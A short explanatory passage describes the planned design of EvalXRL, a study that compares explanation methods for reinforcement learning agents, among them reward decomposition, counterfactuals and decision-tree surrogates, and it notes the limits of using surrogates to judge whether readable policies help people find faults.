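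Rachum and colleagues published the design of EvalXRL in August 2026, before running it. They plan to begin with three or four methods, including reward decomposition and counterfactual analysis, and add others, such as decision trees and programs, if resources allow. They warn that language models read text differently from how people read images, so a method that helps one may not help the other. In EvalXRL, a decision tree would be a surrogate for a broken agent rather than the policy in control, so even a good result for trees would not show whether people find more faults when the policy itself is readable.
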